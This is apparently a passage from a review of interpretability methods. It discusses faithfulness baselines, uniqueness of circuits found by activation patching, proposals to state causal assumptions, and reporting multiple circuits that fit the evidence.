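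Circuit studies need a random-weight baseline because faithfulness is a ratio. Suppose a randomly initialized network has a logit difference of 0.02, which falls to 0 when the whole network is ablated. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.018 then has a faithfulness of 0.9, even though the network can't do the task. Vig's group avoided this problem for gender bias by measuring total effects in a randomly initialized GPT-2. Such a baseline can show that a result depends on training, but not which of several faithful circuits in the trained model is the right one.

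Testing a circuit on new prompts, as both Makou and colleagues and Li and Subramani did, guards against circuits that fit only the prompts used to find them. Similarly, though, passing this test doesn't show that a circuit is unique, because many different copying circuits passed it.

### Stating the assumptions

If several circuits fit the evidence, a claim about one of them depends on further assumptions. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) list three for activation patching: the chosen components include all the relevant causal pathways, the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behavior of interest. They want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, explain what justifies it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and describe how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

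Lin and Liu's evidence that researchers neglect this is limited. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them. They report that a second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't check the main texts.

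The proposal is still useful because it shows readers which test to look for. Wang's group, for example, tested the first assumption by measuring completeness, and found sets of heads for which it failed badly. But listing assumptions without testing them would leave the choice between circuits unresolved.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, propose matching each claim to one of Pearl's three levels of causal questions: association, intervention and counterfactual. A probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request shows an association. A patch that changes how often the model refuses shows the effect of an intervention on the tested prompts, but not that the patched component is the only refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new kinds of attack. Joshi and colleagues place circuit discovery at the level of intervention and describe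 its evidence as "not yet a unique localisation".

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in one particular case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a request it accepted. Researchers can answer such questions by rerunning the same prompt with the change. Joshi and colleagues note that evidence at the right level may still fit several explanations. Circuit researchers therefore have a greater need for interventions where the candidate explanations predict different results.

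### Prediction without uniqueness

Researchers who judge explanations by their usefulness can reply that a circuit doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what interventions will do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similarly practical view of explanations. Wang's group used their circuit to predict correctly that repeating "Mary" would cause errors, even though the circuit was incomplete.

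The reply works only for interventions where the possible circuits predict the same result. In the network with units A and B, someone who had found only circuit A would expect setting A to 0 to switch the output off, but the output would not change because B would still supply it. The circuit for indirect object identification has the same weakness, since its predictions failed for the worst sets of heads in the completeness test.

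When several circuits fit, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one. For the small network, a researcher would report that either A or B is enough to produce the behavior. Someone who wanted to disable the behavior would then know to remove both.
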